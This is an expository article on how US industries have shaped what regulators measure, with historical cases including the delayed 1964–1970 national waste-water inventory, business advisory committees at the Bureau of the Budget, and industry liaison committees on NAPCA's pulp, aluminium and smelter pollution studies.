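# Industry influence over what government agencies measure and evaluate

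## How regulators get their facts from the industries they regulate

Government agencies that regulate an industry need to know how much its factories discharge, how often its products fail and what a safer process would cost. They learn much of this from the industry itself, through questionnaires, licence applications, company reports, studies by paid consultants and meetings with trade associations. Industry influence over measurement is the effect that firms and their associations have on what an agency counts, how it counts, and who may see the results. It comes before lobbying over the rules. An agency will struggle to set a limit on a pollutant, or to defend one in court, if nobody has measured the pollutant. Contact between an agency and industry is by itself little evidence of such influence, because an agency that never spoke to industry would ask bad questions.

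### Why agencies depend on firms

Firms own the plants, keep the records and employ the people who understand both. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) distinguish general knowledge, such as how an air pollutant affects health, from knowledge of particular operations. Universities and government laboratories can produce general knowledge, but they start out knowing less than firms about operations and usually don't catch up. This is especially true of changes that nobody has made yet, such as what a new process would cost or how long a factory would need to retool. Tai (2025) gives another example, the tests of new chemicals that the US government receives under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

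In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines, tried to regulate cigarettes but knew far less about them than the industry did. Its head, David Kessler, wanted to establish that manufacturers were adding nicotine. FDA chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The information that helped came from current and former industry employees, who talked in confidence, and from patent applications in which tobacco companies had boasted of their control over nicotine levels. When Philip Morris let the FDA's team look round a factory, nobody on the team had been inside one before.

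Legal power to compel answers is of limited help. An agency can demand only what the legislature allows, has to know what to ask for, and can seldom tell a partial answer from a complete one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires chemical companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances, and in 2004 the fines for failing to do so ran up to $25,000 a day. Coglianese and colleagues report that when the EPA offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had held studies back, they produced 11,000 of them. Some companies said the rules had been unclear, which may well be true, but the EPA had still been without the studies.

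Much data collection is also voluntary. In the 1960s American businesses faced about 775 federal statistical reports, and according to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Government Reports and Statistics* (1968), only a sixth to a fifth carried stated penalties for not answering. In a wider count in 2003, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, found that 38.4% of all approved information collections (questionnaires, surveys and reporting duties) carried a penalty for not answering. Another 39.7% had to be answered to get a benefit, such as a licence, and 21.9% were entirely voluntary.

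### Where influence can act

A figure depends on several decisions before anyone uses it, and firms can affect each of them.

1. Whether anyone collects the data. A trade association persuades the budget office that a survey would overburden its members, and the agency never sends it out.
2. What the agency asks: the scope, the definitions, and the threshold below which nobody need report. A form exempts spills under 100 litres, and a plant that leaks 90 litres every day reports nothing.
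3. Who measures, and by what method. A drug company runs the trials on which the regulator will judge its drug.
4. Who sees the result. An agency publishes a national total and keeps each plant's figure secret.

Some forms of industry influence are easier for critics to spot than others. A threshold is printed on the form, but a survey that was never sent out produces no figures to dispute. Firms may not even have to lobby to keep data from being collected, since a company that expects trouble from a measurement has good reason not to make it. Bias in a company's own testing can stay hidden until people are hurt. Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex, which reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States before the company withdrew it.

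### Capture and consultation

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) includes a stricter definition by Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence, in which the regulator adopts, for private reasons such as a future job, a policy that an informed public would reject if it could organise without effort or expense. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic account, in which some groups win systematically because they have more at stake and organise more easily, with a newer one in which the industry brings officials round to its way of thinking, without needing a bribe or job offer.

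Agencies routinely consult the people their decisions affect. Tai (2019) lists the usual channels: advisory committees (groups of outsiders who advise an agency but cannot decide for it), written comments, testimony at hearings, personal meetings and social gatherings. Capture can occur through any of these channels, but their use is evidence only of consultation. A charge of capture is a claim about the outcome and why the agency chose it, and an agency may accept an industry's suggestion simply because the suggestion is right. Even in bank regulation, where contact is very close, Baxter (2012) thought that something much more complicated than capture was going on.

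An advisory committee is cheap and quick to set up, but too many industry members can tilt its advice towards commercial interests. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes this risk for regulators of AI.

Wagner uses "information capture" to mean the use of excessive information, deliberate or not, to gain control over a regulatory decision. US law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule and sets no limit on the length or number of comments. A well-funded industry can therefore keep sending technical submissions, follow-up memoranda and petitions, and can threaten to sue. Public-interest groups have to read all of this material to answer it. Their costs rise while the subject gets harder to explain to donors, and at some point they drop out. The agency's staff are then left with a record that favors industry and a threat of litigation only from industry.

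In older theories of capture, the official is weak or self-interested. Wagner argues that capture can happen even when officials resist as hard as they can and firms plan only to answer thoroughly. She blames what she calls filter failure, meaning that no rule makes participants sort and shorten what they send, as page limits do in appeal courts. Public attention does little to make up for this. Wagner and two co-authors searched twenty years of major newspapers and found mentions of only about 15% of ninety EPA standards for toxic air pollutants.

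Steven Croley, another legal scholar, found almost no support for the theory. He argued that when one group gives an agency biased information, its adversaries will have the chance to rebut it. Wagner would answer that by then the adversaries have stopped taking part. They disagree largely about who was still participating when the agency decided, and attendance lists and comment files can often settle that for a particular case.

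### Getting firms to tell

Coglianese and colleagues study the opposite problem, in which an industry tells regulators too little. They model it as a game between firms. All the firms avoid a rule if none of them tells the regulator about a hazard, but if one does, the rule applies to them all. Their example is a payoff table for two firms, A and B, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B stays silent | B tells |
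|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A tells | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

Each firm does best when both keep quiet, so silence can last, but it is fragile. If A thinks B will tell with probability p, silence is worth 10(1 − p) to A and telling is worth 8(1 − p) + 6p. Telling is therefore better for A when p is above 1/4.

In the second version, B gains from regulation, perhaps because it can comply more cheaply than A. B gets 11 if it tells while A stays silent, and if both tell they get 4 and 6. B will tell regardless of what A does. A foresees this and tells too, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Something like this happened in the 1970s with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), spray-can propellants that damage the ozone layer. Most of the industry opposed a ban. S.C. Johnson, which had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used few CFCs, announced that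 it would give them up, and officials learned that a ban was feasible.

A regulator seeking awkward facts can look for the firm with the least to lose by disclosing them, or it can change firms' incentives with penalties, amnesties and favours. The authors argue that both methods work best off the record, because other firms punish one that talks. A former retail executive told them of abuse from trade-association leaders and of competitors who tried to delay his company's building projects. They therefore prefer telephone calls and private meetings to hearings and advisory committees for getting such facts, and they defend more secrecy in government than most administrative lawyers would.

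The paper's argument about how officials learn is persuasive but uncomfortable, because outsiders cannot distinguish a private call in which a company reveals the truth from one in which it talks an official out of a survey. The paper accepts this risk and advises regulators to check each source against others and to remember who has misled them before.

### The case for asking industry first

The practical case for consulting industry is strongest when an agency is drafting its questions. Suppose a form asks paper mills for tonnes of waste per year, but the mills record only concentration and flow. Some will convert the figures correctly, some will guess and some will throw the form away. An engineer from the industry could fix the form in an afternoon. An EPA official told Coglianese that without such help the staff would be leafing through textbooks and "writing rules that are ridiculous".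 Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, thought the US road-safety agency might never have finished its rule on tyre labels if it had not given the job to an official who had spent thirty-five years at a tyre company.

Consultation can also make forms less of a burden to answer, which was a goal of the Federal Reports Act of 1942. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business wrote that government paperwork could make the difference between profit and loss for the smallest shops. Firms in an industry seldom all agree, however. The committee reported that some small businessmen suspected an "unholy alliance" between government and big business, in which large companies used official statistics, including small firms' answers, to compete against them. An agency that consults only the largest firms may produce a form designed around their needs.

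Better questions and a trade association's endorsement should both improve the response to a survey. People who cooperate will also answer follow-up questions, whereas a company under subpoena tends to answer only what it was asked.

### What a voluntary survey can miss

Who responds matters because the firms that answer may differ from those that don't. In a hypothetical industry, 100 plants together discharge 1,000 tonnes of waste a year. The agency does not know the total and sends every plant a voluntary questionnaire.

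| | Plants | Tonnes per plant | True total | Replies | Tonnes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dischargers | 20 | 40 | 800 | 5 | 200 |
| Small dischargers | 80 | 2.5 | 200 | 60 | 150 |
| All | 100 | | 1,000 | 65 | 350 |

The 65 replies average 350 ÷ 65, or about 5.4 tonnes. Multiplying that by 100 plants gives about 538 tonnes, which is 46% too low even though every answer was true and nearly two-thirds of the plants replied. The response rate doesn't indicate the size of the error, because the estimate would have been exactly 1,000 tonnes if the 65 replies had come from 13 large and 52 small dischargers.

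An agency that knows which plants are large can correct its estimate by averaging each group separately. Twenty large plants at 40 tonnes each and 80 small ones at 2.5 tonnes each give a total of 1,000 tonnes. But this works only if the large plants that reply resemble those that don't. If the five that replied discharge 25 tonnes each and the other fifteen discharge 45 tonnes each, the true total is still 1,000 tonnes, but the corrected estimate is 700. The agency can't find the missing 300 tonnes from the replies alone, so it has to measure some of the plants that didn't reply or make them answer.

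The way an agency asks for information can also affect who answers. In 2000 the EPA surveyed about 1,800 water suppliers. It mailed forms to about 1,200 medium and large suppliers and sent consultants to visit 603 small ones. Of the small suppliers, 90% took part, compared with 69% overall, which implies a rate of just under 60% for the mailed group.

Agencies can also raise response rates by pledging confidentiality, which means promising not to publish a named firm's data or use them against it. Suppose all 100 plants then reply, but ten of the large ones report 20 tonnes where they discharge 40, and the total comes to 800 tonnes. If the agency published each plant's figure, a worker at one of those plants or a town downstream with its own water samples might notice that the figure was impossible. The pledge has eliminated the error from missing replies, but with only the total published,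 nobody outside the agency can detect the false ones, and the agency can do so only if it has inspectors and may send them in. The law also tends to pair voluntary collection with secrecy. In 1992 a US appeals court exempted virtually all business information that firms hand over voluntarily from release under the Freedom of Information Act, so that firms would keep cooperating.

### Influence, or a slow and poor agency?

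Agencies also fail to complete surveys because they have no money, or because their staff are slow or busy with something else, so an industry may not have caused a delay that benefits it.

To find out whether firms stopped a survey, it is best to start with the order of events. Dated drafts from before and after a meeting with industry show what changed and when. If the plan lapsed before any firm heard of it, the firms did not stop it. Budget requests show whether the agency tried to pay for the work. Lack of money becomes a weaker explanation if the same office, in the same years, approved surveys of other industries that cost about as much and faced no organised opposition.

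The kind of change made to a survey can help show whether a tight budget or industry influence caused it. An agency short of money takes a smaller sample or postpones the survey. Dropping a question that plants could answer from their own files, or promising to keep the answers secret, saves little money, so when such changes follow an industry's objection, influence is the more likely cause. The objection may still have been sound, and it would help to know whether the agency tested the question on a few plants before dropping it.

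The two explanations are often hard to separate because, as von Knebel notes, regulators short of staff and money rely more on firms for information. Private contacts are also poorly documented. Coglianese and colleagues describe officials' notes of them as often brief and formulaic. They cite William West's study of sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before issuing them. New facts from public comments had substantially influenced only one, while informal political processes accounted for fourteen. Those processes include more than industry pressure. But if so much happens off the record, the absence of recorded influence is weak evidence that there was none.

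## The national inventory of industrial waste water, 1964–1970

In the early 1960s the US government had years of records on sewage from towns but very little on what factories discharged. A House subcommittee proposed a plant-by-plant national inventory of industrial waste water. The Public Health Service, which then ran the federal water pollution programme, drew up a questionnaire and sent it to the White House budget office in 1964. The government did not announce that it would carry out the inventory until September 1970.

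Senator Lee Metcalf of Montana blamed the business committees that advised the budget office, and he held hearings on them that October. *Advisory Committees* (1970), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' printed record of the hearings, includes the business committees' reply to Metcalf and the minutes of two meetings at which officials and industry representatives argued over the questionnaire.

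### Clearance under the Federal Reports Act

Congress passed the Federal Reports Act in 1942, after small businessmen complained that government questionnaires were getting in the way of the war effort. Under the Act, an agency that wanted to ask ten or more people or firms the same questions first had to send its form to the director of the Bureau of the Budget, which became the Office of Management and Budget in 1970. The agency could not use the form until the director stated that he did not disapprove, a step called clearance. The director could also rule, with or without a hearing, that a collection was unnecessary "for any reason", and the agency then had to drop it. The tax service and the bank supervisors were exempt.

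The Act set no deadline, so a form could go unapproved indefinitely without anyone rejecting it. William Rodgers, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Metcalf it was odd that the Act gave a budget official far wider discretion to block a voluntary questionnaire than a court had to block a compulsory demand for information. The court would ask only whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant, and no court would review the budget official's decision. Rodgers suggested letting an agency go ahead over the director's objection after about 90 days of negotiation.

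Agencies may have had more freedom from the budget office than they used. Metcalf understood that the Securities and Exchange Commission relied on its own statute and told the budget office about some of its questionnaires only as a courtesy. Edward Berlin, a former lawyer at the Federal Power Commission, which regulated electricity and gas companies, had never heard of this but thought his old agency could have made the same argument.

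### The Advisory Council on Federal Reports

The budget office took advice on forms from the Advisory Council on Federal Reports, which business groups set up in 1942 at the office's request. Private organisations paid for the Council, which had a budget of $60,000 in 1970 and a staff of one man and a secretary. Its 1969 roster included the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. Metcalf complained that the Act gave the Council no legal basis. Its chairman, Charles Stewart, replied that the Act let the director hear "interested persons" and that no further authority was needed.

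The Council had standing committees for industries such as chemicals, meat packing and railways, and it set up a panel when a form fell outside their fields. In Stewart's account of how a meeting worked, members had usually seen the form in advance. A budget official chaired the meeting, the agency explained why it wanted the data, and the members went through the form, often line by line. The budget office then made its decision without them.

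Stewart defended an all-business membership by saying that these were the people who would have to fill in the forms. He thought they would be less frank in front of consumer or labour representatives, and that the agency was there to speak for the public. His defence would be reasonable if panels discussed only drafting, but his own list of proper questions for a panel included whether the agency had legal authority to ask, whether it needed the information, and sometimes whether it would keep the answers confidential. A panel could also recommend against sending out the form at all.

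Outsiders had little access to the committees. In December 1968 the Consumer Federation of America asked for seats on three of them, and the budget office refused. By February 1970 the office was opening meetings to consumer groups as an experiment. Metcalf's bill would have given consumers at least a third of the seats on most such committees. Congress eventually regulated advisory committees across the government in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972.

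### The meeting of June 1964

The panel on the waste-water survey met from 9.30 a.m. to 4.45 p.m. on 9 June 1964. Twenty-six people came from industry, including representatives of US Steel, the petroleum and chemical associations, and the makers of paper, cars and beet sugar. Fifteen came from government, nine of them from the Public Health Service. The attendance list shows nobody from a conservation or consumer group. The minutes attribute most remarks only to "industry representatives", so it is hard to tell whether an objection had wide support or came from one person.

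Judging by the item-by-item discussion, the form covered the water a plant discharged, the share it treated, laboratory test results and spending on pollution control. State agencies would fill in the form where they had the information and mail it to plants where they didn't. Answering was voluntary, although some six to twelve states had the power to compel a reply. The survey left out plants connected to municipal sewers, acid drainage from mines, and brine from oil fields.

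Industry's first complaint was that people would misuse the figures. The form covered what went into a river but not the effect on the river, and a company might be accused of abuse in the newspapers even if it met every state requirement. The Public Health Service staff answered that they had data on stream flow and that later studies would cover water quality.

The panel also said that pollution control belonged to the states, which dealt with plants daily and had earned their confidence. The staff replied that many states knew "absolutely nothing" about what was going into their streams, and that some could not spare one person for the project. Forty-one state agencies had offered to cooperate, but some on the industry side claimed that state officials privately thought the form inadequate. They wanted the government to study one river basin at a time instead. The staff preferred to have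 the plant data before starting on a basin. Phineas Indritz, who worked for the House subcommittee, pointed out that the basin studies would not be complete until 1971.

Industry had spent three or four years on its own survey, which covered 36 industries. The National Association of Manufacturers was summarising the results by region, without company names. Some firms had still not replied, and panel members predicted that the government would do worse. The members could make that happen by declining to take part, and some indicated they would be reluctant to join a second survey.

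Industry feared the burden of an excessive mailing. The staff still planned no reporting threshold, because even a small plant could have a significant effect on a stream. Industry also raised trade secrets, arguing that a competitor could analyse a plant's waste and work out its processes and yields. The staff said they saw no point in publishing a plant-by-plant list, but according to the minutes, someone also noted that Congress was interested in specifics.

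Some of the criticism was useful. The staff dropped a question about tests on sewage after industry said nobody ran them. They also agreed to rewrite the instructions on laboratory results so that each industry would report only the tests relevant to it. The panel found that the question on spending would credit a plant that spent $5 million on treating its waste, but not one that spent the same amount on producing less of it. Two questions on treatment had a similar weakness, since a plant that only skimmed off oil could report its water as treated, while one that recycled its water would seem to have done less. Industry wanted both questions dropped, but the staff kept them and said the states would add explanations.

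The meeting ended with no recorded decision on the survey and no date for one.

### The House report and the meeting of August 1968

Four years later the survey still had no clearance. On 24 June 1968 the House Committee on Government Operations' *Critical need for national inventory of Industrial wastes* called for the inventory again. Rodgers quoted the report as calling it "disgraceful" that the inventory "has been delayed and obstructed for over four years". By then the water programme had moved to the Department of the Interior, under the Federal Water Pollution Control Administration.

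The business panel met again on 13 August, seven weeks after the House report. Twenty-seven people came from industry, four of whom had also attended in 1964, and thirteen from government. Again the list includes nobody from a conservation or consumer group, as the Senate subcommittee's lawyer later pointed out. James McDermott of the water administration said his colleagues had simplified the form after talking to other agencies and the states. The administration's commissioner, Joe Moore, said the government needed to know what pollution control would cost, and that he would rather get the figures by cooperation than by compulsory legislation.

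This time the panel questioned whether the government needed the data at all. Members argued that federal officials could set water quality standards only where a state had failed to, and that setting a standard did not require knowing what each plant discharged. They added that if the federal government had to step in, it would need a more comprehensive survey than this one. Each point is arguable, but together they implied that the proposed form was never worth sending.

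The panel suggested updating a consultants' report, *Cost of Clean Water*, or asking the states first and surveying plants only where a state had no data. Moore had met officials from 35 or 40 state agencies and found that their laws, procedures and abilities varied widely. A large company would also have to report separately to many states. But the water administration admitted that it had not made full use of the states and promised to work more closely with them. Several trade associations again mentioned their own surveys, but they had promised their members confidentiality and could not hand over company data. Officials had also already found that the associations' figures were not comparable with one another.

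Confidentiality took up much of the meeting. The form no longer carried a confidentiality pledge, and industry said that firms would withhold information as a result, making the results misleading. Companies expected the data to reach the newspapers and the courts. Panel members argued that nobody should base legal action on answers a plant had given voluntarily, and pointed out that the Public Health Service usually pledged confidentiality when it collected air pollution data.

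Officials said they did not intend to use the answers to prosecute individual companies. However, they needed data for the official record of enforcement conferences, where state and federal representatives dealt with polluted waters. Under 1966 amendments, companies had to supply data if a majority at such a conference approved. Firms could leave out trade secrets, and officials could sample the water themselves. The officials agreed to reconsider the point.

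Industry's warning deserved to be taken seriously, because refusals by a few large dischargers can make the total from a voluntary survey badly wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 plants. But a pledge would have kept individual plants' answers from the public, and the House subcommittee wanted those answers, so a voluntary survey was never likely to satisfy both sides.

Smaller disputes followed over the wording. Companies considered their output and employee numbers confidential, and someone proposed tick boxes with ranges for the number of employees. The form asked about pollution control as far back as 1948, the year of the first federal pollution law, and industry replied that company books seldom recorded the costs separately. Officials said firms needed to report only the information they had. At the end, the Interior Department's representatives said they would carefully review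 their plans in light of the discussion.

### Who held up the survey?

In a press release before his hearings, Metcalf charged that the advisory committees had held up the inventory for seven years. Rodgers agreed, telling the Senate Committee on Government Operations that the haggling had "one demonstrable policy effect: no inventory was approved." Stewart answered on 22 October 1970 that the charge "could not possibly be true", because the Council and its committees had no authority to delay anything. He wrote that they had raised legitimate questions when the budget office asked for comments, and he blamed the delay on the "apparent lethargy" of the department that wanted the survey. Stewart's main job was president of the Machinery and Allied Products Institute, which had two representatives on the 1964 panel, though he wrote that he was speaking only for the Council.

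The announcement came six years and three months after the first panel meeting, so "seven years" is too high. The House committee's figure of "over four years" in June 1968 also implies a total of a little more than six.

Stewart was right about the Council's formal powers. Budget officials chaired both meetings, the panels took no recorded vote, and in August 1968 the next step was up to the Interior Department. He also had some evidence of lethargy. In August 1970 Rodgers asked the budget office for a copy of the form. Its clearance officer, Roye Lowry, replied that he had none because the water agency was "still considering" suggestions for changes. Rodgers said these suggestions were years old by then. The move from one department to another may also have caused delay.

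Elsewhere in the same letter, however, Stewart wrote that Interior had let the survey lie dormant "in deference to OMB", when it could have pushed for approval with some technical modifications that the budget office had brought to its attention. By this account, Interior's delay was not simply laziness. The minutes attribute no objection to a budget official at either meeting. Some of the modifications probably began with the panel, although the budget office may have added others.

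The changes that officials had conceded by 1968 were small and could hardly have taken years. The remaining disputes were over confidentiality and whether the government needed the survey at all, and on both the panel's position would have left the public knowing less. Neither set of minutes records officials citing a shortage of money. Influence is therefore a more likely explanation than slowness. Without evidence of what passed between the budget office and the two departments from June 1964 to July 1968, nobody can divide the blame for those four years. Metcalf blamed the committees for the delay, although the budget office had the power to end it. Most likely, the panel gave the budget office reasons to withhold clearance and the departments chose not to fight.

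Some of Metcalf's other charges were weaker. He accused the committees of thwarting a Federal Trade Commission survey of who owned the country's leading corporations. Stewart replied that the budget office had approved the survey and that the House Appropriations Committee had refused to pay for it. In March 1968, two agencies put a questionnaire on air pollution from power stations before the utilities committees. Stewart said the industry helped to improve the questions and then urged companies to reply, on the understanding that the public would see the results. Metcalf said instead that the committees had delayed a national air pollution survey and won a promise of secrecy. If Stewart was right, a pollution survey could get through the same system in the same year, at least when the industry was willing.

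Critics called the budget office a bottleneck, but Stewart defended it. "God bless it", he wrote, because without a bottleneck every agency would send out whatever forms it liked and businesses would be overwhelmed. He conceded that the office might occasionally hold wider meetings, with consumers and labour present, on subjects such as pollution and product safety, as long as business still had its own session first.

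### Utilities' payments to consultants

The budget office and the Federal Power Commission had a similar dispute with industry over how much electricity and gas companies should disclose about their payments to lawyers, publicists and other outside professionals. A 1958 order required the larger companies (Classes A and B) to report only payments of $25,000 or more. In November 1968 the Commission proposed that they list payments of $5,000 or more in detail and group smaller ones by category. The utilities committees called this an onerous burden and asked to keep the $25,000 threshold. The budget office told the Commission to weigh its needs against the burden again. In December the Commission proposed the same $5,000 threshold and also asked for a simpler listing of payments above $600.

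The final rule required a detailed listing for payments of at least $10,000 by Class A companies and at least $5,000 by Class B companies. It required the simpler listing for other payments above $600. The table shows what each version would require for three possible payments.

| Payment | 1958 rule | December 1968 proposal | Final rule, Class A | Final rule, Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Not listed | Simple | Simple | Simple |
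| $7,000 | Not listed | Detailed | Simple | Detailed |
| $15,000 | Not listed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |

A simple entry gave the payee's name and address, the main kind of service, and the amount. A detailed entry also gave a fuller description of the service, the project or legal case it was for, and the account the company charged. Stewart called the modifications minor and said that the threshold had in effect fallen from $25,000 to $600. On these figures, he had a good case. The industry's visible gain was that Class A companies could omit the extra details for payments between $5,000 and $10,000. A regulator setting electricity prices may want those details to see whether customers are paying for a company's lobbying.

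Berlin, who had worked on the rule at the Commission, described industry as much more powerful. He testified that his job was to get forms through, and that he soon learned this meant placating the committee chairmen, Mr Quig and Mr Hasenberg. Nobody had to tell him that he needed their agreement. The Commission negotiated for about a year and a half before it could publish a proposal. In his view the committees determined what the budget office would accept, rather than advising it.

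By 1970 Berlin was counsel to the Consumer Federation, which supported Metcalf's bill, so he had a side in the argument, but he was also describing his own work, and not very flatteringly. Stewart was right that the committees had no power to decide, but Berlin's account can still be true. If an agency's lawyer believes that the budget office will back the chairmen, he will settle with the chairmen first, and the budget office may never have to refuse him.

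The industry asked for $25,000 and did not get it, which suggests that it did not have a complete veto. But this doesn't show what the Commission gave up before it made a formal proposal. Stewart's account begins in November 1968, and if most of Berlin's year and a half came before that, the $5,000 figure may already have been a compromise. Drafts from those months would show whether it was. Erma Angevine, the Consumer Federation's director, complained that industry had three chances to change a rule: when the agency drafted it, when the public commented, and when the final version went back to the budget office. The public had only the comment period. Stewart denied that the budget office cleared final rules with the committee chairmen and said that it only informed them.

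### Approval, and the end of voluntary surveys

The waste-water survey moved forward when Congress took it up again. On 17 September 1970 the House Committee on Government Operations held a hearing on the executive branch's long delay and on how the inventory could help to enforce the Refuse Act of 1899, which banned dumping waste in navigable rivers without a permit. Three weeks before the hearing, Lowry still had no form to send out. Rodgers reported that David Dominick, who now headed the water agency, told the House subcommittee that month that the inventory would go ahead. By 22 October the budget office had approved the survey, "very recently" according to Stewart. The timing suggests that the approval came more from the hearing than from any solution to the old objections. Rodgers could not yet say whether the questionnaire would include any useful questions.

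Congress soon made the argument over voluntary answers much less important by passing the Clean Water Act of 1972. *David Dominick, Commissioner of the Federal Water Pollution Control Administration (1969-1970)*, an oral history from the EPA Alumni Association, describes the first drafting of the law. The Act made it illegal for a plant to discharge pollutants through a pipe or ditch into the nation's waters without a permit from the EPA or an EPA-approved state. A permit limits the discharge and specifies what the plant must measure and how often, and the plant submits the results in regular discharge monitoring reports.

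With that, Congress settled most of what the panels had fought over. Firms must answer, and filing a false report is a crime. States can run the permit system if they meet federal requirements. Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't withhold discharge data from the public on those grounds. The government can also use a plant's own reports against it in court. According to the 1964 minutes, someone on the panel had said that a compulsory survey might be the only way to get information that could serve as an indictment of an industry.

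Plants still take most of the measurements themselves, so the Act also lets inspectors enter and take samples. Factories that discharge into municipal sewers generally don't need one of these permits, and the 1964 questionnaire left them out too.

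## Contracted studies of pulp, aluminium and smelter pollution, 1968–1970

While the waste-water survey waited for clearance, the National Air Pollution Control Administration (NAPCA), part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, paid engineering firms to study pollution from one industry at a time. It wanted to know where the pollution came from, what could control it and at what cost, so that it could decide which research to fund. NAPCA gave each study an industry liaison committee, whose members read and commented on the contractor's work in progress. According to William Rodgers, the law professor who had attacked the delay to the water survey, committee members received $100 a day plus expenses.

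Rodgers also represented two citizens' clean-air groups. In February 1970 he asked NAPCA for the minutes of the pulp and smelting committees. He got them in June and later gave them to Metcalf's hearing, together with minutes from the aluminium committee. The attendance lists include only company and trade-body staff, contractors and federal officials.

| Study | Contractors | Committee | What it saw before publication |
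|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, lead and zinc smelters | Arthur G. McKee & Co., with the Stanford Research Institute | Seven company members, later fourteen | A progress report and the draft final report |
| Pulp mills | Environmental Engineering, Inc., with J. E. Sirrine and others | Twelve paper companies and the industry's research council | Two progress reports, then draft chapters |
| Primary aluminium | Singmaster & Breyer | Thirteen members from producers and their trade association | By mid-1970, only the draft questionnaire |

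### Who held the plants' figures

McKee's engineers had surveyed 30 of 34 smelters by the time the smelting committee first met, probably in June 1968. (The printed minutes give the date as June 1970, but the second meeting took place in October 1968.) Rodgers testified that the smelter data were coded so that no figure could be linked to a particular smelter in court. The pulp contractors also visited mills, and the companies asked them in July and November 1969 not to refer to any individual mill. NAPCA said it had never meant to.

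The aluminium companies got the strictest confidentiality terms. At their first meeting, in March 1970, they worried that the Justice Department might treat a joint effort by competitors as a breach of antitrust law. The department declined to approve anything in advance and warned them about disclosures that could weaken competition. In May NAPCA agreed to amend the contract so that Singmaster & Breyer would not show a company's raw data to other companies or to NAPCA. The firm would release only combined figures that concealed their source, and it would sign a secrecy agreement with any company that wanted one.

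Antitrust law is a good reason for not showing one producer's costs to another, but it hardly explains why NAPCA, which was paying for the study, couldn't see them. Without individual plants' figures, the agency could not have checked an average, identified the dirtiest plant or used a plant's figures in an enforcement case.

A few members of the aluminium committee also went through the draft questionnaire with the contractor, who then cut questions that had no direct bearing on installed control equipment and added more on costs. Members doubted that the form would produce meaningful material balances, especially for fluorine. A balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves in its products and collected waste, and the difference gives a rough check on what escapes. Their doubts may have been sound, but without the balances NAPCA would have had less to test reported emissions against.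 The minutes record no decision on this, or on whether the study would cover the casting shops, which some members wanted left out. The form still had to go to the budget office, where the business advisers of the Advisory Council on Federal Reports could have taken another look at it.

### Sulphur recovery in the pulp study

The pulp committee argued about sulphur recovery at all four of its recorded meetings. The contractors had studied ways to remove sulphur from a mill's waste gases so that the mill could reuse it. In March 1969 the companies complained that the first progress report gave sulphur recovery too much importance. They feared that an agency enforcing pollution limits would read about the process and demand it at a mill where it wasn't feasible. The reply was that this section happened to be ready early and might be quite small in the final report.

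In July the second progress report had a chapter on sulphur recovery. The companies wanted the material grouped with future technology, because most of the work was still at the pilot stage. D. R. Monti of NAPCA answered that some pulp producers had themselves asked the government to help pay for such projects, so the agency needed to know whether the projects were worthwhile. His colleague Gene Tucker insisted on a separate chapter but agreed to add qualifications. In November the companies liked the new wording better but still objected to the chapter, which the contractors seem to have renumbered by then.

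In January 1970 the companies asked to replace "concluded" with "assumed" and to add "theoretically" to the summary. This time they also had evidence. Pilot work at Georgia-Pacific had confirmed that carbon particles came through with the recovered sulphur and appeared in the paper as black spots, and another member's pilot plant had shown that the process would break even at best.

The chapter stayed in, with more caveats. The black spots were a good reason for caution, and NAPCA might not have heard of them without the committee. But in March, ten months before anyone mentioned the spots, the companies were worried about how regulators would use the idea.

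### Corrections and concessions

Many of the pulp committee's comments simply corrected errors. A vent described as 24 feet across was 24 inches, and a mill on the contractors' list had closed. Some comments made the industry look dirtier. One member said the figures for particles and hydrogen sulphide from a recovery boiler, which burns spent pulping liquor, were much too low. Another thought a sulphur dioxide figure of 4.9 pounds should be 15 to 20. Members called other figures too high, and after new tests the contractors cut the figure for sulphur dioxide from lime kilns to a trace.

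The companies consistently wanted pollution control to look more expensive. The contractors had priced labour at $5.50 an hour, including 22% for benefits such as holidays and sick pay. When the companies asked for 30%, the contractors agreed but lowered the basic wage to $4.25, which kept the total at $5.50. The contractors did much the same with capital costs, raising the indirect share from 20% to 30% without changing the total.

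The companies had more success on the interest rate. The draft used 10%, and they considered 20% more reasonable. In November NAPCA kept 10% and offered a footnote. In January Tucker conceded that 10% had probably been a mistake and promised a column for each rate. If a mill bought equipment for $1 million and paid for it in equal yearly instalments over ten years, each instalment would be about $163,000 at 10% and $239,000 at 20%, or 47% more. Printing both was fair to readers, since the right rate depends on what else a company could do with its money.

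Some changes had little to do with accuracy. The companies feared that the report's forecast of a wood shortage in the South would raise the price they paid for wood, and they also argued that mills choose their sites for reasons besides wood. The contractors agreed to play down the forecast. In November the committee asked them to remove all recommendations from a passage it found too editorial, and to delete a comparison of two kinds of dust-collecting equipment. In January the contractors proposed that mills keep cost data in a standard form, so that regulators could judge how pollution control affected an industry's finances. One member doubted that this was possible across the industry, and the lead contractor, E. R. Hendrickson, demoted the proposal from a research priority to a suggestion. Standard accounts would have let outsiders test the companies' claims about cost.

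The committee also got tall chimneys added to the report's list of control methods. These chimneys reduce ground-level pollution near the mill by spreading it over a wider area, but they don't reduce the mill's emissions.

### The smelter report

P. W. Spaite of NAPCA told the smelting committee at its first meeting that he wanted advice from individual experts. A member, called Mr A in the minutes, preferred that they give an industry view and proposed that companies supply collective opinions for McKee to work into the report. Spaite had no authority to approve a formal arrangement. By October 1968 NAPCA had doubled the committee to fourteen, and its members now spoke for the industry.

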